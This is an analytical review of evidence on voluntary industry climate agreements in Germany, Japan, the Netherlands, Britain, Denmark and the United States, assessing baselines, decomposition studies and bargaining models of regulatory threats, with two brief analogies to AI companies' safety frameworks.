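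An effect of this size would overturn the cement result, but there are reasons to doubt it. The data start in 1995, the year of the first declaration, so the original participants have no earlier period for comparison. The sectors outside the declaration include farming and various services, which would be unlikely to have followed the same path as steel or chemicals.

The model also controls for energy use, so it compares industries as if they used the same amount of energy. This largely removes the energy savings that most associations had promised, and the estimate mainly reflects the choice of fuel. It would include the effect of a switch from coal to gas, but mostly exclude that of a more efficient furnace.

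The model gives each industry its own constant, which absorbs everything about that industry that stays the same over time. If an industry took part throughout the period, the model can't separate the effect of participating from that constant. The estimate must therefore come from industries whose participation changed during the period. Electronics and hard coal mining joined in 2001 and 2002, for example, but Parlow and Hövelmann don't explain which changes they used.

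The EU's emissions trading scheme became German law in 2004 and mainly affected heavy industry. Some of the later emissions cuts that Parlow and Hövelmann attribute to the declaration could be the result of the scheme's binding cap. Their comparison group can't support an estimate of 25% or more, though they are right that most earlier studies were descriptive and that a comparison group would help.

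### Why monitoring was not enough

Böhringer and Frondel hypothesized that industries promise hardly more than business-as-usual, and that outsiders can't easily tell whether they have promised more. The evidence for the second hypothesis is stronger, since nobody could run even a simple before-and-after test on 17 of the 18 associations. But this also limits what anyone can say about the first, because if outsiders can't tell effort from business-as-usual, neither an industry nor its critics can show whether it made an effort.

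RWI could establish whether an industry was on track to meet its target. To find out whether the declaration had made a difference, it would have needed a long run of earlier data for each industry, and ideally for similar industries outside the declaration. The paper's subtitle, "Monitoring is Not Enough!", refers to this limitation.

Böhringer and Frondel suspected that these earlier data did exist. They asked how associations could have chosen their targets without a record of their past energy use. They also pointed out that an association that had promised only business-as-usual would be reluctant to publish figures that showed it.

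The European Environment Agency had the same problem in a wider review of six environmental agreements. It found signs of improvement during some of them, but monitoring and reporting were too poor to show that the agreements were the cause.

Better data would not have made the targets tougher, so Böhringer and Frondel wanted the government to negotiate absolute targets with individual firms. They admitted that this would cost more to administer, and thought emissions trading might work better. Jochem and Eichhammer (1997), in *Voluntary Agreements as a Substitute for Regulations and Economic Instruments*, were more hopeful about the declaration. They argued that such agreements could become as successful as regulation if everyone involved treated the numbers as "moving targets", to be revised as the work went on. Germany did revise its targets in 2000, under government pressure. But a revised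 target can still just match business-as-usual, and setting a tougher one requires knowing what business-as-usual would be.

Frondel later led the monitoring project at RWI. Its reports for 2009 to 2012 still measured progress from 1990, because the agreement set its targets relative to that year. The government used the reports to decide whether industry had earned a tax discount, which depended only on whether industry had met those targets.

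## Did Japan's Keidanren plan achieve more than business-as-usual?

The Keidanren plan, which ended in fiscal 2012, beat its overall goal of bringing emissions from industry and energy conversion below their 1990 level by a wide margin. Those emissions averaged 12.1% below 1990 over fiscal 2008 to 2012, according to Keidanren (2014), which Keidanren (2022) still describes as "substantially overachieving the initial target". Komiyama reports that 84 of 114 industries met their own targets. In July 2014 the Japanese government concluded that the plan had been "sufficiently successful".

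These figures are probably accurate, but they don't show how much of the drop would have happened without the plan. The plan seems to have led some smaller companies to set targets they otherwise wouldn't have, but nobody has shown that it cut emissions below business-as-usual. The main study critical of the plan has serious problems, so it doesn't settle the question.

### The official case

Komiyama's best evidence is that the 34 core industries cut their energy use or emissions per unit of output by an average of 17% from 1997 levels, when their targets averaged 10%. Komiyama argues that this was harder than it sounds, because Japan had already improved its energy efficiency by more than 30% since the oil crises of the 1970s.

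Industry also did better than the rest of the country. Its emissions in 2008 to 2012 were 14.3% below 1990, while those of shops and offices were 45.1% higher and those of households 40.9% higher. The plan covered most of industry but only about a fifth of commercial emissions. Shops and offices are still a poor comparison group, because services were taking up a growing share of the Japanese economy and the two sectors' emissions would probably have diverged without the plan.

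The government based its verdict on the work of a review committee chaired by Yoichi Kaya, president of the Research Institute of Innovative Technology for the Earth (RITE). Its members included current and former chairs of the working groups that had reviewed the industries every year, and Keidanren's secretariat joined the discussions. The participants knew the plan well, but some were judging a process they had helped to run.

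In *Overview of the Voluntary Action Plan in Japan and Quantitative Analyses* (2015), Akimoto, Tokushige and colleagues at RITE broke down the 84 successes by type of target. Industries met 29 of 39 absolute targets and 55 of 75 intensity targets, which is almost the same rate. However, 41% of the industries with absolute targets achieved at least one and a half times the cut they had promised, compared with 23% of those with intensity targets. A recession would produce this pattern, since falling output makes an absolute target easier to meet and often makes an intensity target harder.

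The recession also affected the headline figure. Japan for Sustainability's *Japan's Major Industries Reduce 2010 CO2 Emissions by 12.3% from 1990* (2012) reports that emissions rose by 5.3% between fiscal 2009 and 2010. Emissions in fiscal 2009, the low point of the financial crisis, were therefore about 17% below 1990 levels.

The plan would appear to have cut emissions by almost a fifth if measured against Keidanren's forecast of 8.4% above 1990 levels, but Keidanren made that forecast years before the crisis.

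### The power companies and the credits

The power companies promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions per kilowatt-hour to 9% below the 1997 level but ended 5% above it. The Fukushima accident in March 2011 explains part of this. TEPCO, the utility that owned the plant, emitted 0.375 kg per kilowatt-hour in fiscal 2010 and 0.525 kg in fiscal 2012. But TEPCO's emissions per kilowatt-hour were already 10% above their 1990 level in fiscal 2008, before the accident.

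Keidanren's 12.1% only partly reflects this failure. Kiko Network pointed out in 2012 that Keidanren assigned emissions from electricity to whoever used it. Its total therefore left out emissions from the power that utilities sold to households and to industries outside the plan.

Companies could also count credits for emission cuts elsewhere, often in other countries. TEPCO's credits lowered its reported figure for 2008 from 0.418 to 0.332 kg. In Komiyama's table of eight large industries, electronics makers and gas suppliers narrowly missed their targets on their own performance and met them only with credits. The credits may have paid for real cuts, but they did not make production in Japan cleaner.

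Even the official sources disagree about some results. Akimoto and colleagues put the chemical industry at 0.90 against a target of 0.85, which would be a miss. Komiyama also puts it at 0.90 but gives the target as 0.93, which the industry would have met. For the steel industry's energy use per unit of output, Akimoto and colleagues give 1.02 and Komiyama gives 0.84. Neither presentation explains these differences.

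### A baseline with no progress in it

Akimoto and colleagues got the figure of 0.83 by comparing each industry's emissions with what they would have been if every unit of output had still required as much energy and carbon as in 1997. They used each later year's actual output, which usefully removes the effect of changes in total output. But like RWI's 1990 baseline in Germany, this method credits the plan with all technical progress since the starting year.

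How much that was depends on the trend one chooses. An improvement of 30% between 1973 and 1997 is about 1.5% a year. At that rate, efficiency would have reached about 0.82 by 2010, almost exactly what the core industries achieved. The comparison is rough because the 30% covers the whole economy and expensive oil drove much of the early improvement.

Using more recent years as the baseline leads to a different conclusion. Tokushige, Akimoto and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis on Emission Reduction Efforts of GHG Emissions in Japan*, found that Japan's energy use per unit of GDP had improved little since 1990 compared with many other industrialised countries. If industry's progress had also stalled before the plan began, 0.83 would be a real departure from the earlier trend. Whether the German cement industry's target was ambitious also depended on the choice of starting year.

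Akimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline estimates have "large uncertainties". They considered comparing participating industries with others, but the data for the two groups differed too much. So they tried several indirect tests.

In one of these, they asked whether industries had met their targets only because of the recession and the 2011 earthquake. They assumed that output had kept growing at its 1990–2006 average rate, and estimated how efficiency would have changed with it. Of 14 associations that had met absolute targets, 12 would still have met them. The two exceptions were industrial machinery and steel, which is one of Japan's largest emitters. The steel industry had promised to cut its energy use to 90% of the 1990 level and reached 89.3%, but without the downturn it would have ended at about 93%. Four associations that had missed intensity targets would have met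 them if output had kept growing.

This is decent evidence that most of the successes were not just due to the recession. It doesn't show that the plan caused them, because the test adjusts only for the recession and doesn't estimate what would have happened without the plan.

In another test, Akimoto and colleagues looked for signs of deliberate effort. Factories use some energy however much they produce, so energy use per unit tends to fall when output grows and rise when it shrinks. The researchers therefore identified industries that had improved whether their output grew or shrank. Their chart labels that group "Improvements achieved through reduction efforts!?" The question mark is warranted, because an industry that replaces old machines on a regular schedule would also improve steadily, with or without a plan.

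The most direct evidence of effort comes from two investments in the steel industry. Replacing steam-powered generating units with more efficient ones cost about 2,700 yen per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, and feeding waste plastic into coke ovens cost about 13,000 yen per tonne. Steelmakers accepted some of these costs, but after 2005 they tended to avoid the plastic equipment. Two case studies can't show how common such spending was, and Akimoto and colleagues had adequate cost data for only a few measures.

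### Splitting a fall in emissions into its causes

Lu, Sugino and colleagues (2021), in *Success and Failure of the Voluntary Action Plan*, reached a less favourable verdict. Their paper, which the journal *Energy Policy* published in 2022, uses a method called decomposition to separate cleaner production from other reasons why emissions change. It starts from an identity that holds for every sector:

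sector's CO2 = total output of the economy × sector's share of that output × CO2 per unit of the sector's output

A change in the first term produces the scale effect, in which a larger economy emits more if nothing else changes. A change in the second produces the composition effect, for example when cement shrinks relative to other industries. A change in the third produces the technique effect, the only one of the three that could reflect better equipment or cleaner fuel.

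Suppose a sector emits 100 tonnes. The economy then grows by 20%, the sector's share of output falls by 25%, and its emissions per unit of output fall by 10%. Its emissions fall by 19 tonnes, to 81 (100 × 1.20 × 0.75 × 0.90). The method that Lu and colleagues use divides this drop among the three changes in proportion to their logarithms. Economic growth adds 16.4 tonnes (the scale effect), the sector's smaller share of output removes 25.9 (the composition effect), and lower emissions per unit remove 9.5 (the technique effect). These add up to the full 19-tonne drop. Most of the reduction comes from the sector shrinking relative to the rest of the economy.

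Keidanren now publishes a similar breakdown. In fiscal 2020, emissions from its industrial members were 24.3% below their 2005 level, and Keidanren attributes a drop of 22.9% to lower economic activity. Most of that period came after the original plan ended, and the pandemic cut production in the final year.

Lu and colleagues applied their method to 197 sectors of the Japanese economy and examined 26 that took part in the Keidanren plan. Between 1990 and 2011, composition effects reduced emissions in 18 of the 26 sectors, but technique effects did so in only 11. Lu and colleagues conclude that the plan contributed little and that a carbon tax or a national emissions trading scheme would work better.

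Pig iron and cement make a good contrast:

| Sector | Type of target | Composition effect | Technique effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig iron | Absolute | −76.8 million tonnes | −37.0 million tonnes |
| Cement | Intensity | −29.6 million tonnes | +12.7 million tonnes |

Both sectors shrank relative to the economy, which lowered their emissions. Pig iron also became cleaner per unit of output, while cement became dirtier.

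Counting sectors gives a tiny industry as much weight as a huge one. If we add up the tonnes instead, the results are slightly better than the 40% suggests, since technique effects cut the 26 sectors' total emissions by about 10 million tonnes. But this cut is entirely due to pig iron, as the other 25 sectors together emitted about 27 million tonnes more.

### How far to trust the decomposition

Lu and colleagues studied 1990 to 2011, but Keidanren launched its plan only in 1997. They found that technique effects in manufacturing raised emissions most between 1990 and 1995 and reduced them after 2000. Their total for the whole period therefore includes several years of increases from before the plan existed. The reduction after 2000 is some of the better evidence in the plan's favour.

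It is not strong evidence, however, because energy prices also rose in the 2000s and the study doesn't account for them. Large companies also had legal duties. Japan's Energy Conservation Law required about 12,000 companies to report annually, appoint energy managers and write long-term investment plans (Kimura and Noda, 2014).

The final year, 2011, is also a problem. Japan lost much of its nuclear power that year, so generating every factory's electricity emitted more carbon dioxide. The decomposition shows this as a worse technique effect for the factory, even if the factory used less electricity than before.

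The study's electricity figures are also crude. The government's data on each sector's consumption contained implausible jumps, so Lu and colleagues held each sector's share of national electricity use at its 1995 level. In a later dissertation that includes the study, *Essays on the Impact of Carbon Mitigation Policies on Abatement and Innovation*, Lu acknowledges that this ignores each sector's own improvements. The method is particularly unfair to a shrinking industry. Because the industry is assigned its old share of the country's electricity while producing less, its estimated emissions per unit rise even if its plants become more efficient.

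Falling prices could also distort the study's results, as they could the electronics industry's sales-based figures. The study takes output from national input-output tables, which record it in yen, and Lu describes no adjustment for price changes. Falling prices might help explain why cement looks so much worse in the study than in Keidanren's figures, where its emissions per unit of output were the same in 2004 as in 1990.

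The results table also contains apparent mistakes. Mining and limestone have identical figures, and industrial equipment and machine tools have nearly identical ones, so the 26 rows seem to describe only 24 distinct sectors. This doesn't change the main result, because technique effects would then have cut emissions in 10 of 24 sectors, still about 40%.

The equations also swap the symbols for composition and technique, and the dissertation repeats the error. The table's columns for the two effects seem unlikely to be swapped as well, because the composition effect is negative for cement, which shrank, and positive for beverages, which grew.

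Lu and colleagues' criticism of energy intensity targets overstates what their data show. They write that aluminium was the only sector with such a target where the technique effect cut emissions. But their table also shows a cut of 3.3 million tonnes for petroleum products, and Komiyama lists the oil refiners' target as an energy intensity target.

### Did the plan work better in industries with few firms?

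Lu and colleagues also found that technique effects were more favourable in concentrated industries, where the four largest firms held most of the market. They suggest that the public, the government and the industry association can put more pressure on each firm when there are only a few. Large firms also have more money for research.

This would be encouraging for AI safety frameworks, since only a few companies build the most capable models. But the relationship is weak. Market concentration explains only about 12% of the variation between sectors (R-squared 0.12), and the t statistic of 1.84 is below the usual significance threshold of about 2.06 for a sample this size. The study also measures technique effects in tonnes, so a very large sector such as pig iron can strongly influence the result. Concentrated industries may also differ in other ways, and Lu notes that competition and firms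 leaving the market could affect the pattern.

### What individual companies did

Some researchers have studied companies' decisions instead of total emissions. *The effects of voluntary action plans on energy-saving investment* (Sugino and Arimura, 2011) examines investment by Japanese manufacturers. Wakabayashi's dissertation, *Empirical research on effectiveness of a Voluntary Action Plan on the environment*, examines when companies set their own climate targets. It includes a 2016 study with Arimura.

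Wakabayashi analysed 764 companies from a 2013 survey, about two-thirds of which had a target. In any given year, a company without a target was about twice as likely to set one if its association had already joined the plan. The effect was largest for companies with fewer than 300 employees, which were almost four times as likely to set one. There was no clear effect for companies with more than 3,000 employees.

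This is probably the best evidence that the plan changed anything. It is also plausible, because large companies already had staff working on energy, while a small one might not have considered its energy use until its association asked. But most associations joined around the time of the Kyoto Protocol, so the plan's effect is hard to separate from the protocol's. Companies covered by the Energy Conservation Law were also about twice as likely to set a target. And setting a target doesn't necessarily cut emissions, least of all at small companies, which have less to cut.

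An emissions trading scheme in Saitama, the prefecture next to Tokyo, allows a better comparison. Since 2011 it has set targets for large energy users, and it can name those that miss them but doesn't fine them. Lu compared 143 manufacturers in the scheme with firms outside it and found that the scheme increased research and development. A second analysis, which also covered plants in Tokyo's scheme, found no difference in energy efficiency between plants with targets and plants without them once the schemes were running. The prefecture set Saitama's targets, so the scheme is a test of targets without fines rather than of limits that industry chooses for itself.

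### Why both verdicts can rest on true figures

The cement industry shows how the official and academic verdicts can both be based on accurate numbers. Officials can report that the industry met its target for energy use per unit of output and that its emissions fell. Both claims are correct, but so is an economist's reply that the target was no better than the 1997 level and that emissions fell because Japan was making less cement.

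For industry as a whole, the official reviewers asked whether companies had kept their promises and become more efficient than in 1997. Lu and colleagues asked whether cleaner production explained the change in emissions since 1990. Neither compared the plan's results with what the same industries would have done without it.

The two sides also differ on what the plan was for. In *Role of VA in Japanese policy package*, a presentation from the power industry's research institute, Sugiyama and Wakabayashi (2015) concede that any additional effect is "difficult to analyse" because the plan ran alongside energy taxes and the Energy Conservation Law. But they don't think the plan needed to push firms into costly cuts. In their view, European agreements act like a carbon price and need penalties, while the Japanese plan helped firms find savings that already made economic sense. In fiscal 2006,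 for example, department stores began comparing their energy use so that managers could see how their stores ranked against others of the same size.

That is a reasonable purpose, and Wakabayashi's results for small companies fit it fairly well. But a plan that only helps firms find profitable savings can't replace a carbon tax, which makes further cuts worth paying for. According to Lu and colleagues, Keidanren introduced the plan to avoid government regulation.

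## Did plans backed by a threat, a tax or a bargain do better?

Keidanren and the BDI hoped their plans would prevent a tax or new rules, but neither faced a fixed penalty if its plan achieved nothing. Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands made more explicit bargains with industry. Companies that joined paid less energy tax or were assured that no new tax was coming, and in Britain and Denmark they could lose the discount if they didn't do what they had agreed to.

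Plans backed by a threat, a tax or a bargain probably did a little better than purely voluntary ones. They attracted more companies, and a typical estimate of the extra saving is about 5%. But a company with a tax discount has less reason to save energy. The most careful study, from Britain, found that plants that paid the full tax reduced their electricity use more than plants that accepted a target in return for a discount.

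### How much will a firm promise in order to avoid a law?

The standard economic model comes from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator bargains with one firm, or with someone who represents the whole industry, over how much to cut. If they don't agree, a law may or may not follow. The firm will therefore accept a voluntary cut as long as

cost of the voluntary cut ≤ probability of a law × cost of the cut the law would require

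Suppose a firm's cost of cutting emissions equals the square of the cut, so each extra unit costs more than the last. A law would require a cut of 20 units, which would cost 400. If the law has a 25% chance of passing, its expected cost is 100. A voluntary cut of 10 units also costs 100, so the firm will agree to cut at most 10 units, half of what the law would require.

With this cost curve, the largest share of the cut the firm would accept is the square root of the probability of a law. It would accept up to a fifth of the cut if the chance of a law were 4%, and up to four fifths if it were 64%. A different cost curve would give different numbers, but the firm would still accept more if a law were more likely.

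The firm may also save money by choosing its own methods. If this halved the cost of any given reduction, the firm would accept a reduction of about 14 units instead of 10. This is the best case for voluntary agreements, because the public gets a larger reduction and the firm is no worse off.

Ten units is only the most the firm would accept. Without an agreement, the regulator can expect an average cut of 5 units (25% of 20). If it cares only about that average, it should accept anything above 5, and where the outcome falls between 5 and 10 depends on who bargains better. An industry that writes its own target, as the German associations did, can aim for a cut close to 5.

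*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) used an earlier version of the model and found that a single firm and a regulator can always reach a deal that benefits both. If the law is likely enough to pass, the deal can produce the cut in pollution that is best for society, though it may not.

The threat also has to last. If the chance of a law falls from 25% to 4% after the firm signs, the firm would choose to cut only 4 units, and a non-binding agreement can't make it cut 10. An AI company that wrote its safety framework in response to a bill would be similarly tempted to do less than it promised if the bill failed.

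Industry can weaken the threat of legislation by lobbying. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) treats both the content of the threatened law and its chance of passing as products of politics. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that governments may turn to public voluntary programmes, which are weak tools, when political opposition rules out a tax. If so, some voluntary schemes do badly partly because governments use them when they have no credible threat to make.

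### Free-riding when there are several firms

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate free-riding with two identical firms that each emit 10 units. The government wants total emissions of 16 and will impose a tax of $4 per unit on both firms if they don't get there voluntarily. Their profits would be:

| | Firm B joins | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A joins | A $96, B $96 | A $84, B $100 |
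| Firm A stays out | A $100, B $84 | A $64, B $64 |

If A joins, B earns more by staying out. But if A stays out, B earns more by joining, because the tax would cost B more than making the whole cut alone. So one firm cuts all 4 units and the other cuts none. This meets the target but costs $16, twice the $8 it would cost if each firm cut 2 units. Dawson and Segerson find the same pattern with many firms, some of which join and meet the target while the rest free-ride.

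This result is fairly encouraging, but it depends on a modest target and a tax that is certain to be imposed. If the government wanted total emissions of 12 units, a firm that made the whole cut alone would earn $36, the same as under the tax. With any tougher target, it would prefer to pay the tax, and the two-firm agreement would collapse.

An uncertain threat has the same effect. Suppose the target is still 16 but the chance of the tax is only 25%. A firm then expects to earn $91 (0.25 × 64 + 0.75 × 100) if it lets the agreement fail and $84 if it makes the whole cut, so it won't make the cut. In this example, the tax has to be at least 44% likely before any firm volunteers. So a threat that would lead a single firm to make a reasonable cut can fail to produce any cut in an industry with several firms.

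### The Dutch long-term agreements

The first Dutch agreements on industrial energy efficiency ran from 1992 to 2000. In return for taking part, companies got faster environmental permits and an assurance that the government would not subject them to additional regulation, including energy or carbon taxes (Price, de la Rue du Can and Lu, 2010, *Evaluation of Efficiency Activities in the Industrial Sector*).

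Dutch officials Gerrits and Oudshoff report in *Energy Efficiency through Long-Term Agreements* that efficiency had improved by 22.3% by 2000. To find out how much of that improvement would not have happened anyway, Rietbergen, Farla and Blok looked at how firms' investment behaviour had changed in *Do agreements enhance energy efficiency improvement?* (2002). They estimated that between 25% and 50% of the energy savings in Dutch manufacturing came from the agreements and supporting measures, according to the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel.

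Another chapter of the IPCC report gives a narrower range of 27% to 44% and reports that efficiency improved 50% faster than before the agreements. These figures are consistent, because if efficiency improved 50% faster, a third of the savings would be additional. If the narrower range applied to the whole 22.3%, the agreements and supporting measures would have added roughly 6 to 10 percentage points.

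That is one of the larger estimates for any scheme of this kind, but it covers the whole policy package. A subsidy for a new boiler could save energy even if the company had not signed an agreement. The estimate also doesn't show what a tax would have achieved, although the assurance against new taxes was part of the bargain.

### Britain's test of targets against a tax

Britain introduced an energy tax, the Climate Change Levy, in April 2001. It added about 15% to a typical business's energy bill. Plants in certain industries could get an 80% discount on the levy by joining a Climate Change Agreement, which set a target for their energy use or carbon emissions. A plant that missed its target could lose the discount for the next two years.

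*The Impacts of the Climate Change Levy on Manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2011) compared plants in these agreements with plants that paid the full tax. A simple comparison would mislead, because energy-intensive plants had more to gain from joining and a plant that expected to use less energy anyway could meet a target easily. The paper therefore used differences in eligibility to estimate the effect of the tax. A plant could join only if it used processes that the government already regulated for other kinds of pollution. For example, making glass containers qualified but recycling them did not, although both take a lot of energy.

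Plants paying the full tax cut their energy spending per unit of output by about 16% relative to plants in agreements, and their electricity use by about 20%. (Martin and colleagues report the electricity figure as 22.6%, but their model uses logarithms, which overstates the percentage cut.) The electricity estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 36%, but the whole interval favours the tax. The tax had no significant effect on employment or output, though the study could have missed small losses.

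The results for carbon dioxide are less clear. The best estimate is that full-tax plants emitted about 9% less, but this difference is not statistically significant. These plants may also have switched from electricity to gas or coal. Martin and colleagues conclude that the tax cut emissions by 9.6% to 22.6%. The upper figure is hard to accept because it assumes that emissions fell by the same percentage as electricity use, and most of these plants also burned other fuels.

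The published version, *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014), strengthens the case by showing that eligible and ineligible plants had followed similar trends before the tax.

The agreements may still have achieved something. Plants in agreements had a target and paid a fifth of the tax, while the others had no target and paid all of it. The study had no group with neither a target nor the tax, so it couldn't measure how much energy the targets saved. It does show that the targets cut electricity use by less than the 80% of the tax that the government gave up would have.

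### Why negotiated British targets were still easy

The British scheme had much of what critics of the German declaration wanted, including negotiated targets, targets for individual sites and a financial penalty. The targets were still easy to meet, mainly because the government had to estimate how much firms would improve without the scheme, and its estimate was probably too low.

The British government assumed that energy efficiency would improve by 4.8% between 2000 and 2010 without the agreements, and the average target was 11%. But the European Commission expected British industry to improve by 9.5% anyway, and the government's own trade department expected 11.5% once it included the effect of the tax. The targets therefore required an extra 6 percentage points of improvement under the government's baseline, 1.5 under the Commission's, and none under the trade department's.

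By 2002 the industries reported saving 4.5 million tonnes of carbon a year, well above the 2.5 million they had promised for 2010. Falling steel production accounted for 2.6 million tonnes of this. Without steel and three other sectors with absolute targets, the savings still came to 3 million tonnes.

The rules were also generous. More than two thirds of the sectors chose a baseline year before 2000, so they could count savings from before the scheme existed. Some plants could free-ride, because a plant that missed its target kept its discount if its sector as a whole met its target. This happened in about 250 cases in 2004. Plants could also make up a shortfall by buying emission permits for less than the tax they were avoiding.

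Other economists have defended the agreements. According to Martin and colleagues, Ekins and Etheridge argued in 2006 that the package saved more carbon than a tax without discounts would have, because measuring energy use made managers aware of cheap ways to save energy. This is plausible, and it resembles the case for the Japanese plan. But Ekins and Etheridge relied on the official savings, which Martin and colleagues say may look large only because the government's baseline was too pessimistic.

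Segerson and Miceli's model helps explain what went wrong. It assumes that the firm knows what a cut will cost and that the regulator knows how large the cut is. But British companies had little reason to share what they knew about their costs, because that would have weakened their bargaining position. They could therefore offer to do only what they would have done anyway, as Böhringer and Frondel suspected German industry of doing.

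### Denmark and the price of a tax discount

Denmark introduced a carbon tax on industry in 1993. Energy-intensive companies could avoid it by agreeing to an energy audit, making some of the savings the auditor found and starting to manage their energy use. From 1996 they had to carry out every measure that would pay for itself quickly enough, or repay the full tax discount.

Danish agreements therefore required specific actions instead of a percentage cut. This makes it harder for a company to comply just by continuing an existing trend, although an audit can still recommend investments the company had already planned.

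In *Industrial Companies' Demand for Energy Based on a Micro Panel Database*, Bjørner and Togeby distinguish two effects of an agreement. The gross effect is how much less energy a company used with an agreement than it would have used with neither an agreement nor the tax. The net effect is how much less it used than it would have if it had paid the tax, which shows whether the government did well to accept an agreement in place of the tax.

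In Bjørner and Togeby's preliminary data, which ran to 1995, companies with agreements used about 13% less energy in total and 7% to 10% less electricity. But the tax would have raised the price of electricity by about 15%, and Danish companies cut their electricity use by roughly 0.5% for every 1% rise in price, which implies that the tax alone would have cut use by about 7.5%. Their more detailed calculation gave 8% for the tax, compared with 7% for the agreements in the same model. The agreements therefore saved about as much electricity as the tax would have, or slightly less.

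They warned that the data did not yet include about 200 large companies or any information on investment subsidies, which companies with agreements were more likely to receive. *Energy taxes, voluntary agreements and investment subsidies* (Bjørner and Jensen, 2002) added the subsidies, extended the period to 1997 and found more favourable results. *Effectiveness energy covenants* (Dijkgraaf, de Jong and colleagues, 2010) summarises those results as a 9% cut in energy use and emissions, or 6% after allowing for the tax discount. The subsidies had no detectable effect.

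If "net" means the same as in the earlier paper, the agreements saved 6% more than the tax would have. But Dijkgraaf and colleagues say that the tax was about as effective as the agreements, which is hard to reconcile with that reading. Only 60 of the 3,762 companies had agreements, so the estimate is uncertain under either reading. The IPCC cites another Danish evaluation, by Johannsen, which found that emissions per unit of output fell no faster than under business-as-usual.

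The Danish studies come closest to separating the effect of a promise from the effect of the incentives attached to it. They estimated companies' response to energy prices separately, and the later one also accounted for subsidies. The Danish agreements may have worked as well as a tax or better, while the British ones apparently worked less well than a tax. Denmark's stricter obligations could explain the difference, but so could chance, because there were so few Danish participants.

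### American programmes with no penalty

Public voluntary programmes in the United States are a simpler test, because many had no tax or discount attached. Morgenstern and Pizer, who edited *Reality Check*, a book of evaluations, summarise the results in the magazine *Resources*.

Climate Wise, which the Environmental Protection Agency ran from 1993, asked manufacturers to estimate their emissions, choose how to cut them and report on progress. The agency offered free technical advice. Participants used about the same amount of fuel as similar firms outside the programme and slightly more electricity. The difference in electricity use had disappeared after two years.

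The agency's 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals looked much better at first. It aimed to halve releases of 17 chemicals by 1995, and companies comfortably beat that goal. Several studies linked the drop to the programme. But binding rules already covered some of the chemicals, and a later study that excluded two of them found that participants emitted more than they would have if they hadn't taken part.

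Averages can also hide differences between participants. Dijkgraaf and colleagues describe Delmas and Montes's 2007 study of Climate Challenge, a programme for American electricity companies. The study covered 133 companies, 82 of which had joined, and found no significant effect overall. Early joiners cut their emissions per megawatt-hour by 7.5% a year, while those of late joiners rose by a similar amount. Delmas and Montes concluded that late joiners were free-riding on the green image early joiners had earned.

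The size of this effect is hard to believe. A fall of 7.5% a year adds up to about a third over five years, which would be remarkable for companies with long-lived power stations. Early joiners may also have already been planning to switch fuels. Still, the difference between early and later joiners is a good reason not to judge a voluntary scheme by its first and keenest members.

### Do stronger incentives lead to larger cuts?

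Morgenstern and Pizer put the effects of the energy programmes they reviewed at between zero and 10%, and typically nearer 5%. The programmes with the weakest incentives had the smallest effects, but the differences were small. Incentives made more difference to how many companies joined. A programme that cuts participants' energy use by 5% saves 0.5% overall if participants account for a tenth of the energy used, and almost 5% if nearly everyone joins. Morgenstern and Pizer say almost every eligible British site joined, though Martin and colleagues found a sizable number of eligible plants that hadn't.

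The link between incentives and effects is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how Morgenstern and Pizer classified two schemes. They treat the first German declaration as made without a regulatory threat, which contradicts the European Environment Agency's account. They also put Japan's plan among the schemes with the strongest incentives and effects, but acknowledge that it may not have differed from business as usual. If the German declaration is treated as made under threat and the effect of Japan's plan as unknown, little of the link remains.

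Many experts nevertheless think that threats help. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches are most likely to work when backed by a strong threat. According to the IPCC, the OECD concluded in 2003 that many agreements would perform better if governments had a real threat to use when industry missed its targets. That conclusion was about how to improve agreements, and the IPCC also lists OECD work from that year among the assessments that found little improvement over business-as-usual.

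The IPCC's chapter on policy is more sceptical than its chapter on industry. The industry chapter says that the more successful schemes were backed by a tax or the threat of one, and that they can save energy beyond business-as-usual. It names the Dutch, Danish and British agreements. The policy chapter says that few studies accounted for both business-as-usual and the tendency of the best firms to join, and that the others can overstate what an agreement achieved. The British savings in the industry chapter, for example, come from reports that used the disputed official baseline.

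Price and colleagues were more positive after reviewing schemes in five countries. They found that most companies met or beat targets that had seemed ambitious at first, and some schemes reported energy savings of 3% to 8% a year. But the British case shows that beating a target can be weak evidence that a scheme worked, and the review relied partly on interviews with officials and industry associations.

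One American study, *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, tried to separate the effect of voluntary commitments from that of threatened regulation. It found that the commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat reduced them significantly. If this holds more widely, some of the savings that evaluators credit to agreements would have happened without them, because firms were already preparing for a law.

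The broadest comparison, by Dijkgraaf and colleagues, is also the least favourable to agreements. They examined 78 agreements in 24 OECD countries between 1978 and 2006, and accounted for energy prices, subsidies and regulation. They found that agreements had almost no effect on energy use or carbon dioxide per unit of output, even with strict goals and sanctions. Energy prices, including taxes, had a much larger effect.

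Their method is too crude to settle the question, since its simplest measure counts a large agreement the same as a small one. It could also miss a modest effect. If agreements covered half of industry's energy use and cut that half by 5%, the total would fall by only 2.5%, which would be hard to detect among the other differences between countries. The study is decent evidence against large effects, but it doesn't rule out the 5% that Morgenstern and Pizer considered typical.

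## What led governments to replace voluntary climate plans with binding rules?

Binding rules eventually replaced or overtook all three federation plans, but only the European carmakers were clearly failing to meet their target by then. Most German industries were meeting their targets when the EU capped their emissions. Japan made emissions trading compulsory twelve years after its government had called the Keidanren plan a success. Missed targets therefore can't fully explain why governments adopted binding rules. Germany adopted them because of EU law, and Japan seems to have done so because of a net-zero pledge, a wish to steer investment and possibly trade pressure.

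### The carmakers' promise

The carmakers' target of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre was a compromise. European environment ministers considered a limit of 120 grams in December 1994, and the industry replied that only 160 was achievable (Quandt 2010, *Voluntary Approaches in Climate Policy*). The two sides agreed on the midpoint and relied on labels and taxes to cut the other 20 grams.

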